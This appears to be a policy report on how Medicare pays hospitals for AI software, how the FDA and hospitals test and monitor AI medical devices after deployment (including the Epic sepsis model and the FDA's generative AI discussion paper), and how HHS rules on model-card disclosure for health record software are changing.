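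The patient normally owes 20% of the rate, or $190.10, though many patients have extra insurance that covers it. Medicare pays the rest. The hospital then has to pay the software company. If the company charged a hypothetical $800 per analysis, the hospital would have $150.50 left for its other costs of offering the service.

### The costs the AHA lists

The American Hospital Association (AHA) complains about costs such as validation, maintenance, cybersecurity insurance and storage. In its 2025 comments on paying for software under the 2026 rules, it gave CMS a set of cost factors to consider. Its October letter went further and said inadequate reimbursement had left many hospitals without the resources to invest in AI, but gave no figure for the shortfall.

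Some of these costs don't depend on how often a hospital uses the tool. A hospital has to test plaque software on its own scanners whether it analyzes 50 patients a year or 5,000. A fixed payment per use may therefore be generous for a large hospital and too low for a small one.

Medicare takes some account of the overhead costs of AI tools, such as insurance and data storage. CMS estimates the cost of outpatient services from hospitals' bills and their yearly cost reports, which include this overhead. But hospitals spread overhead across many departments, so little of it may show up in the estimated cost of the software service that caused it. CMS also uses these estimates mainly to divide money among services. If every hospital bought note-taking software, costs would rise for nearly all services, and their relative payment rates would barely change.

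The way companies sell software also makes its cost per patient harder to determine. Auble (2026), writing for the law firm Reed Smith, notes that hospitals may buy it by subscription, by license or for a fee per use. A per-use fee gives CMS a cost for each patient, but under a yearly subscription that cost depends on how many patients the hospital scans. CMS says its payment systems were designed for services that use material resources, not for proprietary algorithms that a company can supply to more patients at little extra cost.

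### Budget neutrality in round numbers

The AHA's worry about other services stems from budget neutrality. CMS says that in calculating the proposed 2027 outpatient rates, it scaled the relative weights of the payment groups so that revising them would not increase total spending. The physician fee schedule, which sets Medicare's payments to doctors, has a similar rule that applies when changes would raise or lower yearly spending by more than $20 million.

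In this invented example, Medicare pays for one million scans at $100 each. CMS then decides to pay $50 each time a hospital uses AI on a scan, and expects hospitals to do so 100,000 times.

| | Before | New payment, same budget | New payment, new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per scan | $100 | $95 | $100 |
| Spending on scans | $100 million | $95 million | $100 million |
| Spending on AI | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
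| **Total** | **$100 million** | **$100 million** | **$105 million** |

With the budget unchanged, the new payment moves money between hospitals. A hospital that performs 10,000 scans and never uses the software loses $50,000. If it uses the software on 2,000 of those scans, it still loses the $50,000 but receives $100,000 in AI payments, from which it has to pay the software company. Before paying for the software, a hospital breaks even if it uses AI on 10% of its scans. The hospitals that lose money would probably include many that can't afford AI.

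Actual adjustments are usually much smaller because CMS spreads them over the whole payment system. In an example unrelated to AI, the American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that CMS multiplied 2026 outpatient rates by 0.9955, a cut of 45 cents per $100, to pay for a limit on how far any hospital's wage adjustment could fall in a year.

The example also leaves out how CMS sets outpatient rates, which makes the AHA's fear less pressing. CMS based its proposed 2027 rates on 2025 claims, and it compares the old and new weights using the same claims. A service that hospitals hardly billed in 2025 therefore has little effect on other rates. If its use then grows, Medicare spends more rather than cutting other rates. Rates for other services fall mainly when CMS raises the rate for software that hospitals already use widely.

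### Who would pay instead

The AHA's demand that other services not lose money corresponds to the last column of the example, which requires an extra $5 million. Patients or their supplemental insurers would owe 20% of that, or $1 million. Premiums cover about a quarter of Medicare's own spending on outpatient care, so they would cover roughly another $1 million. Taxpayers would pay most of the remaining $3 million.

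HHS can't waive budget neutrality for outpatient or physician services on its own, because the Medicare statute requires it. Congress made an exception in a 2003 law that exempted the inpatient add-on for new technology, so those payments no longer reduce what hospitals get for other stays. Holland & Knight (2026) puts the increase in inpatient payments for fiscal 2027 at about $2.1 billion without new-technology cases and $2.9 billion with them. The extra money for those cases also pays for new drugs and implants, so only part of it is for AI, but it shows how the AHA's demand would work in practice.

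An exemption for all AI would be riskier. Companies would have a strong reason to describe any software as AI, and CMS would have less reason to ask whether a new payment was worth more than the services it displaced. A narrower exemption, with a time limit and a requirement to collect evidence, would be easier to defend, but it would still conflict with HHS's hope that AI will lower spending.

### Objections to paying per use

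If Medicare pays each time a hospital runs an AI tool, the hospital earns more by running it more often. A company that charges per use has the same incentive, and extra use costs it very little. According to Auble, CMS has flagged some of the ways hospitals acquire software as a program integrity concern, its term for the risk of fraud and improper payment.

Medicare had this problem in the early 2000s, when it began paying extra for computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Radiologists adopted it widely. In a 2015 *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper, Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms read with and without the software, using data on more than 320,000 women, and found no improvement in diagnostic accuracy. Medicare later folded the payment into the price of the mammogram. Today's programs are far better at reading images, but paying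 per use would still reward a poor program as much as a good one.

Medicare can also start paying for a tool when there is little evidence that it helps patients. Measuring plaque accurately may help a doctor choose a treatment, but CMS began paying for the analysis before any randomized trial had shown that it prevents heart attacks. A New Technology rate reflects what a service costs, not how much it helps patients. But if Medicare waits for better evidence, a small company without revenue may fail before it can finish a large trial.

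Some tools shouldn't need a separate payment because hospitals already benefit from using them, as when scheduling software fills empty appointments or a program lets a radiologist read more scans in a day. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that MedScout, which sells market data to medical technology firms, found that reimbursement determines which AI tools come into wide use. MedScout also found that a shortage of radiologists is leading hospitals to buy AI for extra capacity. The first finding supports the AHA's claim that payment affects adoption, but it doesn't show that the tools Medicare pays for are the most useful.

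### Costs and savings of ambient documentation

Ambient documentation is a good test of whether AI pays for itself, because hospitals have widely adopted it without a separate Medicare payment. The clearest evidence comes from two randomized trials that *NEJM AI* published in 2025.

Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to use one of two AI scribes or to write notes as usual. Physicians with Nabla's scribe spent about 10% less time on each note than the control group. For Microsoft's scribe, the difference was under 2% and not statistically significant. Physicians also reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors. In a trial of 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, Afshar and colleagues found that Abridge's scribe lowered scores on a measure of burnout and saved about half an hour of documentation a day.

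Saving doctors time doesn't necessarily save a hospital money. A salaried doctor who finishes her notes at 5:00 instead of 5:30 is better off, but the hospital's payroll stays the same. The hospital gains financially if she sees more patients, bills for more complex visits or stays in a job she would otherwise have quit. Neither trial was designed to measure whether these gains exceed the cost of the software.

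Holmgren and colleagues found in *JAMA Network Open* (2026) that physicians who adopted an AI scribe billed about 1.8 more relative value units a week. Medicare uses these units to price doctors' work, and at its 2025 rate of about $32 per unit, the increase comes to roughly $3,000 a year per physician. That would about cover a scribe priced at $250 a month per physician, before counting training and support. The study was observational, so the physicians who chose to use a scribe may have differed in other ways.

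But for Medicare, the hospital's $3,000 is an expense. It may be worthwhile if patients get more visits, but less so if the same visits become more expensive. Insurers suspect that hospitals' coding software has the second effect. PHTI concluded in March 2025 that scribes appeared to reduce burnout but that their financial effect was unclear. A year later, the Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, told HHS that the return on AI was also unclear, according to the association's summary of its comments.

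These results give Medicare little reason to create a separate payment for scribes. Hospitals are buying them anyway, and competition between vendors may lower the price. The case for separate payment is stronger for tools that mostly benefit patients or other parts of the health system. For example, if software finds a disease early enough to prevent a hospital stay, the hospital that bought the software may lose revenue.

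### The 2026 payment rules

In its 2026 outpatient rule, CMS made no general change to how it pays for software. It asked for comments on what it then called "software as a service" (HFMA, 2025) and kept setting rates code by code, as it did for plaque analysis.

CMS moved physician payment in the opposite direction from the AHA's request, cutting the value of many services by 2.5% on the theory that doctors become more efficient as they gain experience and technology improves. CMS calculated the cut from five years of productivity figures for the wider economy (Holland & Knight, 2025). It exempted services priced by time, such as office visits, and services new in 2026.

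The cut therefore applied to much of radiology, where AI may well speed up the work, but not to the office visits where doctors use scribes. CMS did not measure whether the affected doctors had AI or had saved time with it. Because of budget neutrality, the cut also raised the rate for all physician services by about half a percent.

Hospitals face a similar assumption about efficiency. ACC's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) reports that CMS estimated the prices hospitals pay would rise 3.2% in fiscal 2027, then subtracted 0.9 percentage points for productivity, leaving a 2.3% payment increase. A hospital that saves labor with AI can use the savings to absorb that reduction, but hospitals that can't afford AI get the same reduction.

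### The 2027 payment rules

CMS's inpatient rule for fiscal 2027, issued on July 31, 2026, will make the temporary add-on payment harder to get. Makers of devices in the FDA's Breakthrough program, which speeds up review of promising devices for serious conditions, have only had to show that their technology met the cost test, because the FDA designation took the place of proof of clinical benefit (Health Policy Alternatives, 2026). CMS will end this exemption beginning with applications for 2028, despite objections from ACC and others. Makers will then have to show that their products substantially improve care. This will slow some useful tools, but it partly addresses the complaint about thin evidence.

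CMS proposed larger changes for outpatient software in July. It would rename the category "software as a medical service" and apply the label to 36 billing codes. It would move 21 of these codes from ordinary payment groups to New Technology groups, at about their 2026 payment rates. Software codes already in New Technology groups would stay there, which should leave plaque analysis at $950.50. CMS also proposed moving 10 codes for algorithms that analyze laboratory tests out of the laboratory fee schedule, so that it would pay for all such analysis in the same way.

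A new label on each claim, "O1", would let CMS track what it spends on software. CMS also asked whether it should pay less when several software codes appear on one claim. Lower payment would weaken the incentive to run extra programs on a single scan.

Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare policy, fairly described the plan as a "structured holding pen", since CMS would collect better data and keep prices steady without settling what an algorithm is worth. The plan also would not add the AHA's listed costs to the rates, because CMS aimed to keep payment close to its 2026 level.

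These are the terms of the July proposal. CMS issued the final rule on November 4, and hospitals should check its tables for each code's 2027 rate. *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reports a general rate increase lower than the proposed one, which Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026) puts at 2.4%. *Medicare will cut billions from 340B, expand site-neutral payments in 2027* (Halleman, 2026) reports that CMS will also cut what it pays hospitals for drugs bought through 340B, a federal discount program, and narrow some price differences between hospitals and doctors' offices. The physician rule, finalized the same day, cuts doctors' pay as well, according to *Medicare finalizes physician pay cut for 2027* (Halleman, 2026). These changes will matter far more to many hospitals than any payment for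 software.

### Rural hospitals and broadband

The AHA's October figures on rural broadband used an old standard of 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. The Federal Communications Commission has since raised it to 100 and 20. The commission reported in 2024 that almost 28% of rural Americans had no fixed broadband at that speed at the end of 2022. That share is higher than the AHA's 22% because the standard is stricter, so it doesn't mean that rural service got worse.

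For AI tools used inside a rural hospital, the cost of the software and the staff to run it matters more than home broadband. Critical access hospitals can recover part of that cost because Medicare pays them based on what they spend, but they still have to cover the share for non-Medicare patients.

The 2025 budget law also created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion over five years. States may spend some of it on helping rural hospitals adopt AI. CMS announced the first awards, to all 50 states, in December 2025. The funding ends after fiscal 2030, so hospitals that use it to adopt AI will need another way to pay the yearly license fees.

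## Testing and monitoring AI medical devices after deployment

The AHA lists validation and maintenance among the costs that Medicare should cover, because a hospital can't assume that an AI tool will keep working as well as it did at first. In February 2026 the AHA also asked for post-deployment monitoring standards for AI-enabled medical devices, with closer checks on riskier devices. These standards would apply only to software that the FDA regulates, which excludes much of the AI in hospitals.

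### Which software counts as a device

Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), a letter of August 13, lists the four conditions that such software must meet:

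- It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record, published studies or guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions. Under the 2022 version, software that gave only one recommendation generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. The AHA supported the change and asked the FDA to make it permanent, since the agency could otherwise resume enforcement.

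| Software | Does the FDA regulate it as a device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags strokes on brain scans | Yes | It analyzes medical images |
| Suggests several drugs to a doctor and shows the guidelines behind them | Usually not | It can meet all four conditions |
| Tells a patient to change a medication dose | Usually | The exemption covers only advice to professionals |
| Schedules visits or drafts notes | Generally not | Its purpose is administrative |

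A product can move between these categories as its maker adds features. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises makers of documentation tools that also generate clinical content to reconsider whether their products are devices.

The fourth condition is hard to meet in an emergency, when a doctor has only minutes to act on an alarm. It also relies on clinicians to catch bad advice, but the experiments on automation bias suggest they often don't.

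In the same August letter, the AHA asked for tighter rules on consumer wellness products. Like most of its requests for stricter rules, this one concerns other companies' products. The January guidance allows a wearable to suggest seeing a clinician without counting as a medical device, as long as it doesn't call the reading abnormal or name a condition. The AHA reasonably doubted that patients or doctors could use such a vague warning, and asked the FDA to clarify the provision or remove it.

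### Premarket review and planned changes

A maker usually has to get the FDA's permission before it sells an AI-enabled device. Most use the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The American Hospital Association put the share at over 96% in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (December 1, 2025). A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process instead. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

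According to Medical Device Network, makers evaluate many AI-enabled devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks. The FDA has said that these tests help establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will perform in changing, real-world conditions.

If a maker changes its software in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to file again. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews as part of the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry.

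Suppose the maker of stroke software wants to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. In its plan, the maker could promise to release a retrained version only if that version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. A version that passes can go to hospitals without a new application. The plan would not cover changing the software to find brain tumors as well.

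Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first of these plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. The plans make it easier to improve software after review, but they deal with changes the maker intends, and a device can also get worse without anyone changing it.

### Why a tool that passed review can fail later

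A hospital may treat older or sicker people than those in the training data, or its patients may change over time. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a sepsis alarm made by Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems. Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the software was raising false alarms.

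Records and routines change too. If nurses start entering blood pressure in a different field, the software may stop receiving it. A sepsis model may have learned that doctors order a certain blood test when they suspect an infection. If the hospital starts giving that test to everyone on admission, the order no longer helps identify who is sick, but the model will still treat it as a warning sign.

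An update can also make a product worse for one hospital's patients, even if it improves performance on average. If the product depends on another company's model, even the product's maker may not know exactly what has changed.

A tool that works can also look as if it is failing. If an alarm prompts a nurse to treat a patient early enough to prevent the condition, the record shows an alarm and no illness, just as it would after a false alarm.

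### One tool in two hospitals

A tool can become much less useful when it moves to another hospital, even if its accuracy stays the same. A hypothetical warning tool has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it raises an alarm for 80% of patients who have a condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it stays silent for 90% of patients who don't. The condition affects 10% of patients in the hospital where the maker tested the tool, but only 2% in the hospital that buys it.

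| Per 10,000 patients | Test hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 1,000 | 200 |
| True alarms | 800 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 40 |
| False alarms | 900 | 980 |
| **Share of alarms that are true** | **47%** | **14%** |

The general formula, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the condition, is:

share of true alarms = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

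At the new hospital, the share of alarms that are real is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. Staff there have to check about seven alarms to find one real case, compared with about two at the test hospital, and may well start ignoring the alarms.

The new hospital could set the tool to raise an alarm only at a higher risk score. If that increased specificity to 98% but cut sensitivity to 60%, about 38% of the alarms would be true. But the tool would miss 80 of the 200 cases instead of 40. Someone who knows the hospital has to decide whether having fewer false alarms is worth missing more cases.

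A vendor that tracked only sensitivity and specificity would see nothing wrong at the new hospital. Monitoring standards therefore need to specify what to measure as well as how often, and the measures should include the share of alarms at each site that are true.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a deployed tool that underperformed is Epic's sepsis model. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. A coin toss would get this right 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, but the researchers found 63%.

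At the alarm setting studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alarms during 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of its alarms were for patients who had sepsis. The low prevalence of sepsis may explain some of the false alarms, but it doesn't explain the missed cases.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which Epic said customers should do before using it. In 2022 STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. Both responses support testing the model locally.

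Hundreds of hospitals were using the model, and the FDA had not reviewed it. The FDA's 2022 guidance later listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device. If monitoring standards had existed in 2019 but applied only to FDA-authorized devices, they would not have covered the model.

### How many hospitals check their tools

Two recent studies used a supplement to the AHA's annual survey to find out how many hospitals test AI on their own patients' data. In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Nong and colleagues reported that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to do these tests.

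In September 2025, ASTP/ONC reported higher figures for 2024. About 82% of the hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% after putting it into use. The increase may be real, but the two studies may also have counted partial answers differently.

Both studies rely on self-reports from hospitals, and neither shows how good the tests were. A hospital that checked 50 alarms once and a hospital with a permanent data science team could both answer yes. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said in 2024 that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. That was probably too harsh on the largest academic hospitals, but self-reported survey answers can't disprove it.

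### Whom the AHA wants to carry the duty

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, according to Mondaq (2025). In its December reply, the American Hospital Association said that the companies that develop and sell AI tools should have to make sure the tools keep working properly. It wanted the FDA to write standards for these companies with performance measures, thresholds that trigger a closer look, and a duty to tell users how well the product is performing.

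The AHA suggested that the FDA base its testing and monitoring requirements for manufacturers on a device's risk. A low-risk product might need only periodic testing, and a high-risk one continuous surveillance. The AHA also found a gap in the FDA's system for reporting adverse events, whose categories of malfunction, injury and death do not cover a model that slowly becomes less accurate. It proposed adding fields for the stability of an algorithm and for differences between the training data and the patients a hospital treats.

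The AHA gave two main reasons for placing the duty on vendors: hospitals struggle to find flaws in systems they can't see inside, a point it repeated in February, and some hospitals, especially small rural ones, don't have the staff for continuous testing. It said this lack of staff has kept many of these hospitals from deploying AI tools.

The AHA also suggested that the FDA could cover more uses of a technology with fewer 510(k) applications if the developer submitted a detailed monitoring plan. It complained that companies generally have to file several applications as they find new uses for the same technology, and that they often pass the fees on to hospitals. The change could bring useful tools to hospitals sooner, but patients would depend more on effective monitoring.

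The AHA wanted to exempt clinical decision support and administrative tools from the monitoring standards. It argued that hospitals often need a decision support tool for only a short time, perhaps six months, and that extra requirements could delay it. This is a good reason to exempt a simple tool that a hospital builds for itself, but a much weaker one for a product that a vendor sells to hundreds of hospitals for years, as Epic did with its sepsis model.

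### Voluntary or mandatory standards

The American Hospital Association told the White House that "voluntary premarket and post-deployment standards" could support safe use of AI. Five weeks later, in December 2025, it suggested that the FDA add "requirements for manufacturers".

The two positions are compatible if the voluntary standards are for AI in general, including tools that hospitals build, and the requirements are only for makers of FDA-regulated devices. The AHA did not explain the difference, and its February request for "standards" could mean either. The choice matters because a vendor with an excellent product has every reason to follow a voluntary standard and publish the results, but a vendor whose product is getting worse has a reason not to check its performance.

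### What only the hospital can see

One objection to the AHA's proposal is that the vendor usually doesn't know what happened to the patient. Its servers may record that the software raised an alarm, but someone has to read the patient's chart to know whether the alarm was right. The hospital also knows when it has changed a laboratory machine and whether its nurses have begun to ignore the alarms.

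This is a serious problem for any plan that leaves monitoring entirely to vendors. That doesn't mean hospitals should monitor the tools alone, because a small hospital often has too few cases to learn much from. Suppose ten patients a year at a rural hospital have the condition, and the tool still detects 80% of cases on average. By chance alone, it would detect six or fewer of the ten in about one year out of eight. A hospital that saw this couldn't tell whether the tool had become worse. A vendor that combined data from 100 similar hospitals could, and it could also notice if one site differed sharply from the rest.

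The practical approach is to split monitoring between the vendor and the hospital. The vendor would supply the measuring system, compare results across hospitals, and fix the product. The hospital would report outcomes for a sample of patients, warn the vendor about changes in its records, and decide whether to keep using the tool. HIPAA allows a hospital to share the necessary records with a vendor that is its business associate.

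The AHA said that hospitals support evaluation and already assess their tools, but asked the FDA to minimize the burden on users. Reviewing charts is the largest part of that burden, and no vendor can remove it completely. The federal training, technical help and possible grants that the AHA suggested would be most useful for chart review.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also divides the responsibility between hospitals and vendors. She told MedTech Dive that hospitals should vet tools and use them responsibly, and that vendors should make sure their products continue to work well, though in her experience "that's not always happening". A hospital can apply this without waiting for the FDA by using its contract to require the vendor to report performance at that site and give notice before changing the model. But small hospitals have little bargaining power, so they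 would gain the most from a federal rule.

### The FDA's paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, makes medical devices harder to test and monitor. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate devices that use generative AI. In September, an HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI.

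Reviewers can test a program that answers "stroke" or "no stroke" on a few thousand scans, but a chatbot that talks to patients can receive almost any question and answer the same one in different ways. The FDA wrote that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The paper contains a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, in four steps:

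1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack.
2. It directs an action, such as by strongly urging a patient to go to the emergency room.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts on its own.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring give the FDA's example of two programs that act with similar supervision. The one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than the one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

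The FDA is considering a method for testing AI devices before sale that resembles the training of doctors. The maker would first test the device's knowledge, reasoning and safety on benchmarks, much like board exams. It would then have to show that the device performs well in clinical work, as a young doctor does under supervision. The maker might run the device on real cases without showing clinicians the results, which is called shadow deployment, or conduct a randomized trial if the risk were high enough. It would test the finished product as users would see it, not just the underlying model.

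For the period after sale, the paper describes three kinds of monitoring. They would not find the same problems:

| Method | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the benchmark tests | Damage from a model update | Changes at one hospital, since the test questions stay the same |
| Having clinicians review a sample of real cases | Wrong or useless answers in practice | Rare errors, if the sample is small |
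| Watching for shifts in patients, data or model components | Early signs of drift | Whether the shift has harmed anyone |

In the invented example of the two hospitals, repeating the benchmark would not reveal the problem, because the tool had not changed. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of alarms would notice the problem quickly. This review needs the hospital's records and probably its staff, so it is the method most likely to conflict with the AHA's wish to spare users extra work.

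The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward. This resembles the exchange the AHA had proposed for 510(k) applications. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts the agency will do this because, in her experience, its device center has been reluctant to make a similar exchange that FDA guidance has allowed for other devices. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority.

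Some makers of generative AI devices will not control the model their product uses. The FDA therefore suggested that the companies behind such models could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which it could consult when reviewing a device. It also asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in another company's model, for instance through contracts. A hospital buying such a device would depend on two companies and might have a contract with only one.

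### The replies

The AHA sent the FDA its recommendations on October 19, the last day for comments, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). It had stated its general position in its August 13 letter, five days before the FDA's paper appeared. In that letter, it repeated its request for risk-based monitoring standards for vendors and developers, and said that existing device rules did not yet fully account for bias, false outputs and drift. It also asked for more examples of which AI products are devices. Covington points out that the FDA did not answer that question in its paper.

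Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that other health care provider groups similarly urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument holds for a model's design but much less for its performance in a particular hospital.

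The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, a general principle the AHA shares. But the AMA represents doctors and the AHA represents hospitals, and if a device's advice harms a patient, the doctor and the hospital may each argue that the other should have noticed the flaw. The AHA's December comments discuss vendors and hospitals but not the individual doctor's liability. The AMA has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability when their systems fail.

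Like hospitals and doctors, the telemedicine lobbying group ATA Action asked for manufacturers to be held accountable, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). The group wants manufacturers to be able to use predetermined change control plans, and it proposed joint federal and state "sandboxes" in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules.

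The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, was more worried about the burden on companies. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supported the risk grid but said the FDA had not given makers a consistent way to place a product on it. It feared the grid could become "a de facto new classification system", in which a small difference in how a product is described would bring much heavier duties. It also wanted the FDA to test devices on specific tasks and avoid broad claims of "competency".

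The Chamber has a point about the comparison with doctors. A doctor who passes an exam in one subject has usually shown judgment that carries over to others, but a model can do very well on an exam and still fail at a simple task not on the exam. Testing each intended task is safer, though it takes more work as the number of tasks grows.

### What the FDA has decided

The FDA has not adopted any of these ideas. The agency says on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any policy change. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to carry out the paper's approaches.

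More than 500 comments gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in early November the FDA still planned to develop a policy. Covington warns that a formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance took several more years.

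Meanwhile, the FDA is testing a way to rely less on early review and more on later monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that the agency's TEMPO pilot program lets companies collect real-world data on digital health devices without first getting premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

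## AI disclosure requirements for electronic health record software

Many of the predictive tools that hospitals use come with their electronic health record software, and the FDA doesn't review all of them. Since January 2025, ASTP/ONC's certification rules have required the software's developer to disclose to hospitals how each tool works and how well it performs. The AHA's October letter listed these transparency rules among the existing frameworks that AI policy should build on. HHS issued a final rule ending them nearly a year later.

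### Why hospitals need certified software

Certification of health record software is voluntary. When a developer applies, a private body authorized by ASTP/ONC checks the product against a list of criteria. Before the recent changes, the list had 60 criteria, covering matters such as security, design and the exchange of records.

Medicare makes certification nearly compulsory by penalizing hospitals that don't use certified software. These hospitals lose three-quarters of the yearly price increase that CMS builds into its inpatient payments. CMS put that increase at 3.2% for fiscal 2027, before the deduction for productivity, so the penalty would be 2.4 percentage points, turning a 2.3% raise into a 0.1% cut. A hospital with $50 million a year in Medicare inpatient payments would lose about $1.2 million.

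HHS said in 2023 that certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*, so a developer without certification has few hospitals to sell to. When ASTP/ONC adds a certification requirement, developers must meet it and nearly every hospital benefits.

### What developers had to disclose

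HHS adopted the transparency requirements in December 2023 in the HTI-1 rule. They cover "predictive decision support interventions", meaning technology that supports decisions by applying relationships learned from training or example data. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, notes that this definition applies regardless of a tool's risk. It includes both a score that predicts which patients will return to the hospital and an alarm for sepsis.

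The requirements became part of the basic definition of a certified health record system after December 31, 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule Overview and Key Dates* (2024). Developers complained beforehand that they had too little time. Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule* describes the EHR Association's worry that the decision support provisions had the earliest deadlines in the rule.

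Developers had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool, officially called "source attributes" and usually known as a **model card**. The card lists the tool's developer and funder, the patients and decisions the tool is for, and when not to use it. It describes the training data, including whether the tool uses characteristics such as race or age. It also includes test results and explains how the developer maintains and updates the tool. Developers also had to assess and reduce their tools' risks and keep those practices up to date.

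Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule required developers to provide this information only for tools supplied as part of certified software. If a hospital bought a tool separately from another company, the hospital's record software had to include a place for the same information, but nobody had to fill it in. For some items, including tests on outside data, a developer could simply state that the information was not available.

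### What a hospital could learn about a sepsis alarm

Suppose a hospital is considering a sepsis alarm that comes with its record software. The entries in this model card are invented, but each belongs to a category the rule required.

| Entry on the card | What the hospital learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on adults at three city teaching hospitals | The tool may not suit children or a small rural hospital | How much accuracy it would lose with those patients |
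| Uses vital signs, laboratory results and antibiotic orders | The alarm may partly repeat what doctors already suspect | How often it would warn staff before they had acted |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% in the developer's tests | Roughly how many alarms to expect | Whether those rates hold for its own patients |
| External validation: not available | The developer can show no test on other hospitals' data | What such a test would find |
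| Updated once a year | When to repeat its own checks | Whether the next version will work better locally |

The hospital can use the performance figures before it has tested anything. If 4% of its patients develop sepsis, it could expect 1,280 alarms per 10,000 patients, a quarter of them real. It could then decide whether its nurses can handle that many before switching the tool on.

But the estimate is reliable only if the developer's figures are. Epic's sepsis model performed much worse at the University of Michigan than Epic had reported, and a model card would have listed Epic's figures. The card could have included a warning that the model needed a local test, but the hospital would still have had to run one.

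### The HTI-5 proposal

On December 29, 2025, six days after its request for information on AI appeared in the Federal Register, HHS published a proposal to cut the certification program by more than half. The proposal, known as HTI-5, is titled "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability: ASTP/ONC Deregulatory Actions to Unleash Prosperity". The office in charge was again ASTP/ONC, which has since gone back to its older name, ONC.

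HHS proposed to remove 34 of the 60 criteria and revise seven. One of the seven was the decision support criterion, which would lose its model card and risk management requirements. HHS also wanted to drop all 13 criteria on privacy and security.

The proposal also covered the federal ban on information blocking, which means interfering with access to electronic health information without a valid reason. HHS proposed to specify that the definitions of "access" and "use" include access and use by autonomous AI systems.

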